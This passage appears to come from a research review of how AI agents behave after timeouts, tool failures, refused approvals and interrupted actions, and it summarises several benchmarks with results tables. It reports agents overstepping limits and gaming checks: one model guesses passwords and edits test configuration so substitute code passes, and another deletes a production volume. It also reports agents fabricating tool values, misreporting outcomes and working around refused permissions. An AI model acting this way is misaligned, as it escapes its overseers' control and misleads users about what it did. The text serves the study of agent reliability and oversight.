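| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the original key in all 40 decisions under every description.

When the key was described as a "candidate recovery key", which may sound like an invitation to use it, Luna used it 11 times but more often left the task unresolved. Explicitly describing the key as unrelated prevented unsafe retries, but Luna then failed to make the safe retry in 18 of 40 cases. A count of duplicates would miss those failures.

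Liu and colleagues then wrote three new phrases of each type. Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the phrases called the useless key some kind of recovery key, 113 of 120 when they called it another key string, and 93 of 120 when they called it an unrelated key string. Wording also mattered within a type. Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40 decisions with the disclaimer "not suggested for use", but in only 25 of 40 with "not an endorsement". The names of the keys had an effect too. Under the original "unrelated" description, Luna chose correctly in 7 of 20 decisions when the valid key was called key-A and in 15 of 20 when it was called key-B.

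The second study offered no key and said almost nothing about how reliable the lookup was. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 with the four options (retry, stop, wait and unresolved) in all 24 possible orders. Half the prompts also labelled the evidence "weak". Both models retried less often when "retry" came first:

| Model and prompt | Retried when "retry" was listed first | Retried when it was listed later |
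|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, evidence labelled "weak" | 38 of 48 | 139 of 144 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no label | 39 of 48 | 142 of 144 |
| GPT-5.4, evidence labelled "weak" | 27 of 48 | 112 of 144 |
| GPT-5.4, no label | 28 of 48 | 123 of 144 |

Liu and colleagues don't know why. For GPT-5.4, the type of task mattered even more than the order. With the "weak" label, it retried all 48 times when the task was to create an issue, but only 16 of 48 times when the task was to start an automated build.

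Across the table, the two models retried without any protection against a duplicate in 648 of 768 decisions, or 84%. The prompt never warned them that the original request might still be running, so a model that took "not found" at face value would have had a reasonable case for retrying. In the first study, which explained the danger and supplied a key, Terra used the original key every time.

Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) also tests models that have little information about whether an action took effect. According to Li, Sun built 81 software-engineering scenarios in pairs. Both scenarios in a pair show the model the same timeout, but the action took effect in only one. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable key or a way to query the action's status.

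Differences between the two studies may explain the gap between Sun's figure and the 0.5% that frontier models achieved in Limbo after a lost reply. Most of Limbo's services let the agent check whether the action took effect, and its tasks explicitly require each action to happen once. Sun's baseline offers no status query. The studies also used different models. Together they suggest that many models will check if they can, and that when they can't, a retry is common unless the agent can ask someone for help.

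A single decision can also mislead about a whole episode. In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In Limbo, a model of the same name duplicated 65% of requests that were still in flight. The tasks and settings differ, and Liu and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' reasoning turned off. But both results could also be true because an agent that leaves a question open gets another turn, and it may then check again, find nothing and resend.

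### Repeating a call that has clearly failed

An agent may also repeat a call after receiving an error message that shows the call was wrong. If the tool it called doesn't exist, for example, repeating the call doesn't duplicate any action, but it wastes time and can trap the agent in a loop. A high rate of such repeats is therefore not evidence that a model would charge a customer twice.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied this problem in six very small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and booking events. Gumaan made each failing call by altering a correct one, for instance by removing a required argument or writing a date in the wrong format, so every model faced the same mistakes. Gumaan then compared how likely each model was to write the failed call before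 and after the transcript included that call and its error message.

In symbols, the *corrective gain* is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + o)

Here *a* is the failed call, *o* is the error message, *C* is the transcript before the attempt, and π is the probability that the model assigns to writing the call. If the error message works as intended, the call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.38, which means the call became more likely after the error message. Spread over the length of the call, this increase multiplies the odds of each token by about 2.8.

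Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards. Gumaan also checked what each model would write if it always chose the most likely next token. Before the failure, none of the models would have written the bad call. Afterwards, they would have repeated it exactly in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and 27% for the largest, but zero for two models in between, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

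Small models appear to repeat a failed call mainly because they tend to copy text they have just seen in the transcript. Gumaan tested whether the cause was instead a failure to understand error messages, by replacing the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The failed call still became much more likely, and this increase accounted for 83% of the total effect. In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, the error message pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the copying effect was far stronger.

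Like a timeout, the neutral acknowledgement leaves the outcome open. A very small model might therefore resend a timed-out payment partly because the payment call is in its transcript. Gumaan didn't test timeouts, so this is a guess. Applying the result to the models in Limbo would be even more speculative. Within the same model family, the effect was weaker in larger models, and a line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. But leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against treating it as a prediction.

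Gumaan found that telling the model not to repeat itself didn't reduce repetition, as we would expect if copying is the cause. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt altogether multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the mistake and made it again.

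## Do agents stop when they cannot go on?

An agent that keeps meeting errors may continue after the evidence shows that it cannot finish the task, or stop when a safe way forward exists. Suppose the payment service rejects the 1,200-dollar renewal because the company's access has expired, and only an administrator can restore it. An agent that tries the charge another thirty times has continued too long. If the charge only timed out and the service honours the request's key, an agent that gives up has stopped too early. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped too early in 19 of 40 RetryBench decisions under one description of a useless second key.

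A score can miss when an agent stops too readily or keeps going when it should stop. An agent that never acts gets full marks if the score counts only harm, such as duplicate charges. If the score counts only completed tasks, another attempt can raise it but never lower it, so an agent does best by trying everything, including actions nobody authorised.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each task two versions that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other, and it earns credit only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that ignores the evidence and acts with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

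### Coding agents at an impasse

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 software repairs from ten Python projects and broke the environment around them. The agent has 80 steps in which it can run shell commands, edit files and declare the task finished, optionally marking the result as unverified.

The benchmark, ImpasseBench, has twelve faults. Six are persistent barriers that the agent cannot remove:

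- The file system is read-only.
- There is no space left to write.
- The agent cannot read the source files.
- The agent cannot change the source files.
- A software library is missing and the agent cannot install it.
- The sandbox that runs its commands disappears early on.

Three other faults block testing but leave the code editable, so the agent should save its repair and report that the repair is untested. Two faults, a Git command that fails once and a sandbox that fails twice, clear up by themselves, so an agent that hands over at the first error fails those cases. In the remaining case, the reported bug is already gone.

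To judge whether an agent carried on too long, Chen and colleagues identified the step at which it had enough evidence to stop. For each fault, they wrote a card, hidden from the agent, listing the evidence required. A program compares every call and its output with the card and marks the first step by which all the evidence has appeared. For a read-only file system, one error message naming the problem is enough. For source files that belong to the administrator account, the agent must have been denied an edit and have either seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. A missing library requires a failed import and a failed attempt to install it. A lost sandbox requires three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of this fault produces exactly two.

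The experimenters chose the threshold of three. An agent doesn't know that the temporary fault ends after two errors, and a real service might come back on the fourth try. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sufficient evidence doesn't prove a repair impossible, so making a few more calls after that point is not a serious mistake.

Most agents kept making tool calls long after they had sufficient evidence that they could not go on. Across eight models, 98.6% of the runs with a persistent barrier reached that point. On average, they reached it after 7.5 steps and then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only 20.3% ended within ten steps of that point, and 34.0% continued until the harness cut them off at step 80.

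In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair a text-parsing library whose files it could not change. By step 13, it had enough evidence to conclude that it could not go on. At step 69 it was guessing passwords, and at step 74 it changed the test configuration so that the tests would run substitute code instead of the locked file. It was still working when it ran out of steps.

Some agents mostly repeated themselves. After losing the sandbox early, Kimi K2.5 exactly repeated an earlier request in 79% of its later calls, compared with 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Others tried to get around the barrier. Chen and colleagues found an unsafe request, such as guessing a password, reading protected credentials or tampering with existing tests, in 3.8% of runs and in 18% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs. They counted these requests whether the sandbox rejected them or carried them out.

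Every run with an unsafe request had at least one after the point of sufficient evidence, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that persistence leads to unsafe workarounds. The timing supports this less than it seems to, because that point comes so early that most of a long run follows it, and because an agent has little reason to guess a password before it has been denied access.

### What an escalation tool changed

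Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with an added tool that ends the run and sends a person a ticket describing the problem. They also told the agents to use it for persistent infrastructure problems they could not resolve, so the results show the combined effect of the tool and the instruction. Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified.

The agents diagnosed the faults no faster. Sufficient evidence came after 7.52 steps with the tool and 7.51 without it. But the calls after that point fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The improvement varied widely between models:

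| Model | Cut off by the harness, without → with the tool | Calls after sufficient evidence, without the tool | Change with the tool | Runs that sent a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 11.1 | −6.8 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 10.5 | −8.9 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 1% | 56.2 | −42.4 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% → 12% | 59.5 | −30.4 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 26% | 66.0 | −30.4 | 69% |
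| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 14% | 67.9 | −45.0 | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1% → 0% | 21.9 | −4.2 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1% → 0% | 14.6 | −0.9 | 20% |

Qwen3-Coder 30B hardly used the tool, but it had little trouble stopping. Without the tool, it ended 96.5% of its runs by marking the work as unverified, which the benchmark accepts. The drawback is that nobody is asked to remove the barrier.

The share of runs with unsafe requests after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. This may be partly because shorter runs leave less time for such requests, and the experiment can't separate that effect from a change in what the agents chose to do.

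The tool also led to some premature handoffs. In ten of 816 runs with the temporary sandbox fault, the agent escalated without writing a repair, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these, all among its 15 runs where the file editor was the first tool to fail. It did not escalate in any of its 87 runs where the shell failed first. GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K2.5 continued in 14 other runs that began with an editor failure. They wrote a repair in all 14, and eight passed the tests.

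A further experiment shows how stopping to escalate can help an agent finish its task. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder 30B 102 new tasks and a harness that detects patterns such as a denied edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused permission change. The harness then adds a reminder listing those observations and a partly completed ticket. If the agent escalated, a script removed the barrier and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. Across five persistent barriers, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

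The model solved 49.0% of tasks with no fault using the new harness and 50.3% using the old one. The sample was too small to rule out a loss of about ten points, so the harness failed the no-harm test that Chen and colleagues had set in advance.

### When a necessary tool has failed

*AgentAbstain* covers offices, shops, travel bookings and other non-coding settings. In 34 of its 263 pairs of task versions, a tool works in one version and always returns an error in the other. Stopping is correct only if the task cannot be done without that tool. For example, if the tool for forwarding email is broken, the agent should carry on, because it can still read the message and send its contents in a new one. In one pair, the agent must look up an account's records in a data-breach database, and no other tool can replace the broken search, so it should stop.

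To pass the broken version, an agent must say that it is not going ahead or ask for guidance. If the task involves changing something, the agent must also have left it unchanged. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models. The middle column below shows how often each model stopped correctly on the broken version, counting only the pairs whose working version it had passed.

| Model | Stopped correctly, if it passed the working version | Passed both versions |
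|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.8% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 70.2% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| GLM-5 | 57.1% | 43.7% |
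| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 45.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.2% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.0% | 25.1% |

A model's scores in the two columns can differ widely. GPT-5 stopped correctly in every pair whose working version it had passed, but it failed the working version in more than a third of the pairs. Each model ran each task only once, and one pair accounts for about three percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

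The models were relatively good at stopping when a tool failed, but much worse when two sources of information contradicted each other. In the three categories where the reason to stop appears only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown the agent that reason. This agrees with ImpasseBench, where the agents usually had the evidence but carried on anyway.

### A search tool that refuses

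A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens if the tool instead reports that it found nothing reliable. For 557 questions, they removed the passages containing the answers from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The tool then returned either irrelevant passages or a message beginning "No reliable results were found for this query."

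On average across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the message raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku responded least, and on one of the two question sets its abstention rose only from 15.6% to 34.2%. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's average abstention over both sets from 57% to 81%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 increased their abstention only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory. Without any supporting passage, they were right in 39% of cases and wrong in about 43%, although the automatic scoring may overstate the errors. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence worked better for these two models, raising abstention to 17.3%.

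The refusals in this test were always accurate because the experimenters knew which answers they had removed. A real tool would have only its search results to indicate whether a question is answerable. With a simple detector tuned to wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable questions, Qwen3-8B abstained in about 26% of the unanswerable cases, up from 14%.

When a search is refused or an action fails, the tool returns a message that it cannot do what was asked, and the model has to decide whether to go on. Continuing after a refused search can be sensible because the model may already know the answer to a trivia question, but it cannot make a payment without the tool. The low abstention rates of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are therefore poor evidence that they would continue after a blocked payment.

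A failed read-back is a closer parallel to the search test, because an agent that can't get the list of charges after a timeout has also lost a source of information. In this case, though, the agent can't rely on memory instead, because nothing in its training shows whether this customer's card was charged a minute ago. Chandradevan and colleagues didn't test such questions, so it isn't known whether the two models would recognise the difference.

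### What a stop leaves behind

An ImpasseBench agent can stop without harming anyone, because the harness saves its code and the unfinished repair is in a sandbox. In the outside world, stopping halfway through a change can do harm, for example when an agent charges a customer for a renewal but doesn't complete it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. It cancels the flight, finds that no suitable seat exists and tells the user that the rebooking failed. The user now has no flight. In a task of this type, seven of the 17 models cancelled a reservation before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Reporting the problem at that stage is honest, but the agent should have stopped before the cancellation, when it could have checked for seats without harming the user.

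An agent that has already passed that point can finish the remaining steps, undo the earlier ones or leave everything as it is for a person to sort out. None of these is always safest. If it finishes by booking a worse seat, it may go against the user's wishes. If it tries to undo the earlier steps, the airline may not reinstate the ticket. Leaving things alone is reasonable if someone will act soon, but the next departure may fill up in the meantime.

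The user can only choose well if the agent says that it has stopped and why. In *AgentAbstain* tasks where agents should have held back, they did so without clearly telling the user in 17.8% of runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count these runs as failures because the user has nothing to act on.

Chen and colleagues say a useful ticket describes the blocked operation and the error it produced, the agent's progress (what it has completed, what remains and what it has verified), the help it needs, and a condition that shows when work can resume. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from runs with persistent barriers. Terra judged that at least 99% fully described the blocked operation, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but only 64.3% fully described the agent's progress. It judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough to act on, ranging from 52.7% of Kimi K2.5's tickets to 92.1%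 of its own. Terra was not told which model wrote each ticket, and nobody has checked its ratings against human judgement.

Failing to report completed steps in a handover is a nuisance in a code repair, where a colleague can inspect the files. It is more dangerous after an interrupted payment, because the agent can write a ticket that describes the outage accurately but omits a charge it had already sent.

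## What do agents do when an approval is refused, withdrawn or left unanswered?

An agent may need a manager's approval before the harness sends the 1,200-dollar renewal to the payment service. Without approval, the charge never happens, and the agent has to decide what to do next. It should respond differently depending on whether the manager refused, stopped the run or went home for the night without answering. It can tell these cases apart only by the text the harness returns in place of a result.

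### How an approval pause works

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe an approval gate for business software. Their system checks that the arguments are valid, that the agent's role may use the tool, and that the role covers the customer or shop involved. It then rates the risk of the call. The rating rises by one level if the call affects more than ten items or cannot be undone, and falls by one if it affects a single item. If the rating is too high for automatic execution, the system suspends the call, saves its parameters and sends someone an approval request. A preview made before the pause describes what the call would change, and the call runs only after approval.

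Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, a page of documentation for an agent-building framework, explains how the paused call resumes. A tool can interrupt itself when a call looks risky. The turn then ends with the status "interrupted", and the program that runs the chat window receives the name and arguments of the waiting call. That program can continue in either of two ways:

- *Respond*: the program supplies the tool's result itself, for example "approved: true" with the approver's email address. The tool does not run again.
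- *Restart*: Genkit runs the original tool again with the same arguments, for example after a person has approved the call or renewed an expired login.

Genkit checks responses and restarts against the session history. A response must match a waiting call, and a restart must keep the call's original arguments, so a forged reply cannot change a $1,200 payment to $12,000.

If a tool only asks for approval of a payment, a response of "approved" means that the payment may go ahead, and the agent still has to make it. A restarted tool runs again from the beginning, so it repeats anything it did before pausing. Genkit's example avoids repeating the risky command by pausing before running it.

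### When the pause breaks

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that the builder of a harness has to make, several of them about approvals, and the ways each can go wrong. The list draws on Crewroom, a harness that Joshi built, and on hands-on tests of ten others, for which Joshi recorded no versions or dates. Of its 83 claims about how a harness should behave, 56 are tagged "Tested" (a test existed in Crewroom and passed), 12 "Believed" (the support is weaker) and 15 "Open" (the question is unresolved or the claim proved false in Crewroom). Crewroom is private and nobody outside the project has rerun its tests, so the list is useful for identifying possible failures but doesn't show how common they are.

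One such failure occurs when the harness shuts down while a question is open. The closing process may answer the request with "cancel", which the harness then treats as a refusal. Joshi tested this case in Crewroom and found that the model received the wrong text after the restart. A related problem can occur in Genkit, which streams the waiting call to the screen before the turn is complete. Genkit advises developers not to treat the pause as durable until the final response arrives. If the connection drops before then, the manager could be looking at a request that the session cannot resume.

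Sometimes nobody is there to answer, for example when a scheduled job asks for approval at three in the morning. The harness can refuse on the manager's behalf after a time limit, or it can wait, which leaves the renewal undone. Of the five other harnesses Joshi looked at, four wait without a limit. For a run that nobody is watching, Joshi recommends refusing at once and telling the model that nobody is present. Crewroom did this for every approval request in Joshi's trial of its unattended mode. The drawback is that the company must decide in advance which actions a night-time job may take.

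A user may also stop the run while a request is open. If the request stays on the screen, a late click on "Allow" can still run the step. Under Joshi's rule, a stop withdraws every open request and the harness rejects any later answer. If several requests are open but the harness tracks only one "current" request, the manager's answer may apply to a call they never saw. Giving each request its own identifier prevents this.

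Circumstances can also change while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose the agent proposes the renewal at nine, the customer cancels at noon and the manager approves at five. In Pan and Hou's procedure, the system executes the action directly after approval, without a second preview, so it could charge the customer for a subscription they no longer want.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy, a program that checks each tool call against a formal policy before the call reaches the tool. LeanGuard ties an approval to the exact action, its arguments, the details shown to the user and a fingerprint of the data that permission depends on. If the subscription's status is part of that data, the noon cancellation changes the fingerprint and the five o'clock approval no longer counts.

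Each approval also works only once. LeanGuard marks a single-use action as spent when it sends the call, before it receives a result. If the renewal then times out, the agent cannot reuse the approval, which prevents a duplicate charge. But if the first request never ran, renewing the subscription requires a new approval.

### What the model reads after a refusal or a stop

Joshi's card on stopping describes one failure that occurs when the user stops a run and this closes an approval request. The harness may report the request to the model as "denied, do not retry", although nobody refused it. Suppose the manager stops the run to correct the customer's address and then tells the agent to carry on. The agent's history now contains an instruction not to retry the renewal, and an agent that follows it will let the subscription lapse. Joshi gives no figure for how often harnesses make this mistake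 or how models respond to it.

Crewroom is designed to send a different text for each case:

| What happened | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| A person, a rule or a safety check refused the call | Who refused, and that the call did not run |
| The agent's current mode does not allow the call | Permission was denied, other tools may be tried, and the person decides |
| The request closed unanswered because of a stop | The call did not run and nobody refused it, so the agent may ask again |
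| The user stopped the run before the call began, or while it was running | One fixed sentence saying that the call was interrupted |
| The process crashed before it saved the result | The outcome is unknown, and the agent must check before repeating the call |

The fourth row covers both calls that "did not run" and calls that "did not finish". An agent needs to distinguish them, because a payment can have gone through only if the call had started. Joshi's card lists separate wordings for the two as the truthful option, but Crewroom uses the same sentence for both.

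In a test, Joshi pressed the keys that stop the run four seconds into a 30-second command. In all three attempts, the harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. Joshi therefore marks as Open the claim that the model receives only accurate information after a stop. The false record also stays in the transcript, where it can mislead anyone who investigates later.

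Joshi argues that a bare "denied" encourages agents to retry or look for workarounds. He recommends that a refusal say who or what issued it and that the action did not happen and, for a strict rule, that it also forbid workarounds. Crewroom's tests confirm that it sends such messages, but the catalogue lists their effect on models' behaviour as an open question. Crewroom also ends the turn after a certain number of refusals. Joshi chose that number without evidence.

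Joshi tested a prompt instruction on a different habit, a small model's tendency to write its closing message twice. The model repeated the message in three of ten runs without the instruction and in five of ten with it. Ten runs are too few to show that the instruction made things worse, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a sentence in the prompt reliably prevents an unwanted action.

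### How often agents repeat a denied call

Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of giving a reason for a denial. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. LeanGuard checked every tool call. In one condition, the model learned only that a denied call had not been executed. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. Each model worked through 278 episodes in each condition.

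When Qwen3.5-2B was told only that a call was denied, it made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. When it was also told the reason, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions, or about 1.4 attempts per action. The last two columns of the table count the denied actions that the agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement.

| Model | Blocked calls per denied action, bare denial | Blocked calls per denied action, reason given | Later carried out, bare denial | Later carried out, reason given |
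|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.4 (426 for 307) | 1.4 (383 for 276) | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 (271 for 141) | 1.4 (144 for 104) | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.6 (91 for 56) | 1.5 (62 for 42) | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5 (88 for 57) | 1.2 (57 for 46) | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.8 (107 for 59) | 1.3 (73 for 58) | 3 | 10 |

The larger models attempted far fewer forbidden actions than the smallest, but they did not reliably respond better to a denial that came without a reason. After such a denial, the 27-billion-parameter model repeated itself almost as much as the 2-billion-parameter one. Giving a reason helped the 27-billion-parameter model a great deal, raising the share of denied actions it later carried out from 5% to 17%. The smallest model repeated itself just as often with a reason as without one.

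Giving the reason raised that share from 5.5% to 9.1% across all five models, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most denied actions still never went ahead, which was often the right result. Over both conditions, LeanGuard blocked 313 calls that the policy ruled out whatever the customer wanted. It blocked another 338 because the agent tried to make changes without the customer's confirmation, which it could have asked for.

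Denials also reduced the share of tasks the models completed. They completed 72.7% of tasks with no checker, 68.9% when denials came without reasons and 70.9% when denials came with reasons. The drop from 72.7% to 68.9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-point difference between the two kinds of denial could be.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each task ran once per condition with a simulated customer, so the two runs could differ before any call was denied. For example, Qwen3.8-27B completed fewer tasks when denials came with reasons, but for 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, no call was denied in the other run. The counts of blocked calls also include some that failed because of malformed arguments or faults in the checker. All five models come from one family.

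A denial under a written policy also differs from a manager's refusal. If a call is denied because "The customer has not confirmed", the agent can get the confirmation and then make the call again, as intended. When a manager simply says no, there may be no missing requirement for the agent to meet. An agent that had learned to treat every denial as a missing requirement might keep trying to satisfy a manager who has already decided. Sankar and colleagues' results do not show how models respond to that kind of refusal.

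### When the agent finds another way

After a refusal, an agent can look for another way to reach the same goal instead of repeating the call, which is often what the user wants. LeanGuard includes a search for small changes that would make a denied call acceptable. It ran this search after the episodes had ended, on 252 calls that the policy had blocked because of their arguments, and found a permitted version of 88. In 64 of these, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. Agents had later made the same change themselves in 22 of the 88 cases and completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. Those agents may have been doing better in general, but this kind of workaround is acceptable because the altered call still has to satisfy the policy.

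Users cannot always tell whether an agent's workaround respects their refusal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After several refusals, the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said.

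Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent may have done nothing wrong, since it could have found a route that needed no permission. The interviewee could not tell whether it had. The account is one person's recollection, with no log to check it against, so it is not evidence that Codex bypassed a boundary. It does show that a harness can enforce a refusal correctly and still leave the user unsure whether the agent obeyed it.

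The disagreement arises because "deny" is ambiguous. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to opening that file, or may want the agent to avoid anything that requires the password. In the second case, finding the same password elsewhere is a serious breach. Salerno and colleagues propose that tools let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Crewroom's texts partly reflect this distinction, because a refusal by mode permits other tools while a strict rule forbids workarounds, but the harness makes the choice rather than the person who clicks "deny".

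Agents should arguably take refusals seriously when their scope is unclear. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In their own survey, 20.6% of respondents said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. An approval may therefore reflect habit, whereas a refusal is usually deliberate. Asking the user how far a refusal extends adds one more prompt, but guessing wrongly can lose their trust.

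Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, let the user choose the agent's response in advance. AC4A is an access-control system that grants permissions such as "read the calendar for July". When the agent lacks a permission, its response depends on the mode:

- *Ask*: the agent requests the permission and, where possible, tells the user exactly what the system denied.
- *Skip*: the agent suggests a workaround that avoids the forbidden data, or asks how to proceed.
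- *Infer*: a language model works out which permission is missing, and the user confirms it before it takes effect.

A fourth mode, called YOLO, grants the missing permission automatically. Sharma and Grossman say it provides no security beyond a log of what the agent was granted. They consider Ask and Skip the safest modes if the user writes the permissions by hand. Infer is more convenient, but hidden instructions in a web page or document could manipulate the model that drafts the permission, and the user would have to notice the manipulation.

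The modes are instructions in the agent's prompt, so a model may fail to follow them. The permission check is separate and blocks the call whatever the model decides. It also blocks some workarounds, because AC4A attaches permissions to data and applies them whether an agent calls a service directly or uses its website. For example, an agent that is not allowed to read July's appointments through the calendar service cannot read them on the calendar page either. This works only if someone has correctly listed which parts of the page show those appointments, because AC4A leaves unlisted parts visible.

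Sometimes a technical barrier stops an agent, not a person's refusal. According to the founder of PocketOS, in April 2026 an agent ran into a credential problem and deleted a production volume, the storage behind a live service. The agent's task was blocked, so it was not retrying a timed-out call whose outcome it didn't know. Because this is the founder's own account, it is weak evidence about why the agent deleted the volume.

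A credential error is also an especially poor refusal because it doesn't show whether someone deliberately withheld access or a login expired, or which other routes are acceptable. Better wording might help an agent choose to stop and ask. An approval gate would protect the volume even if the agent chose badly, but only if the deletion itself required approval, not just the blocked task.

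## Do agents report truthfully what an interrupted action did?

Once an agent has finished with the 1,200-dollar renewal, most people learn what happened only from its final message. That message can misreport the renewal in four ways:

- *False success*: the agent writes that it renewed the subscription, but there is no charge and no new expiry date.
- *An invented value*: the payment service returned nothing usable, but the agent gives a receipt number anyway.
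- *A denied action*: the agent charged the card and tells the customer that it did not.
- *An omitted duplicate*: the agent reports one renewal, but the customer paid twice.

If the agent falsely reports that the renewal succeeded, the subscription lapses because nobody knows it still needs renewing. If the agent denies a charge that went through, someone may charge the card again. If it doesn't mention a duplicate charge, nobody has a reason to issue a refund.

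### Values that no tool returned

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model writes when a lookup fails. The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. To answer, the model has to call a tool, which returns the same unusual result every time. The model should say that the lookup failed. A response counts as dishonest if it gives a value without a warning, or if it declines with a false excuse, such as having no access to account balances. False excuses made up less than 2% of responses.

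Sethi and colleagues mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 688 questions the tools were supposed to be able to answer. It responded dishonestly 10.2% of the time with a neutral prompt and 14.1% of the time when prompted to base its answer on the tool's value. The rate ranged from 12.1% to 24.7% with the standard prompts of three agent-building frameworks, although two of those tests used a simpler procedure.

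The rate depended far more on whether the tool reported an error. With the 14.1% prompt, the results were:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Status "error": a server error or a timeout | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", but empty | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", but out of date | 18.6% |
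| Status "ok", but with unreadable text as the value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", but with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues count a response as a fabrication even if it only repeats the unusable text, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". Such a response would fool nobody, so the higher rates may overstate how often a user would be misled.

The zero for timeouts doesn't show that agents report interrupted payments correctly, because every question asks for information, and a lookup that times out has certainly returned none. A payment that times out may still have gone through, so an agent that reports it as failed can be wrong.

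Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents longer tasks with real files and databases. They made one tool call fail in each run and designed every task so that the agent could recover by another route. Across 2,100 runs, four agents ended as follows:

| Agent | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
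| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

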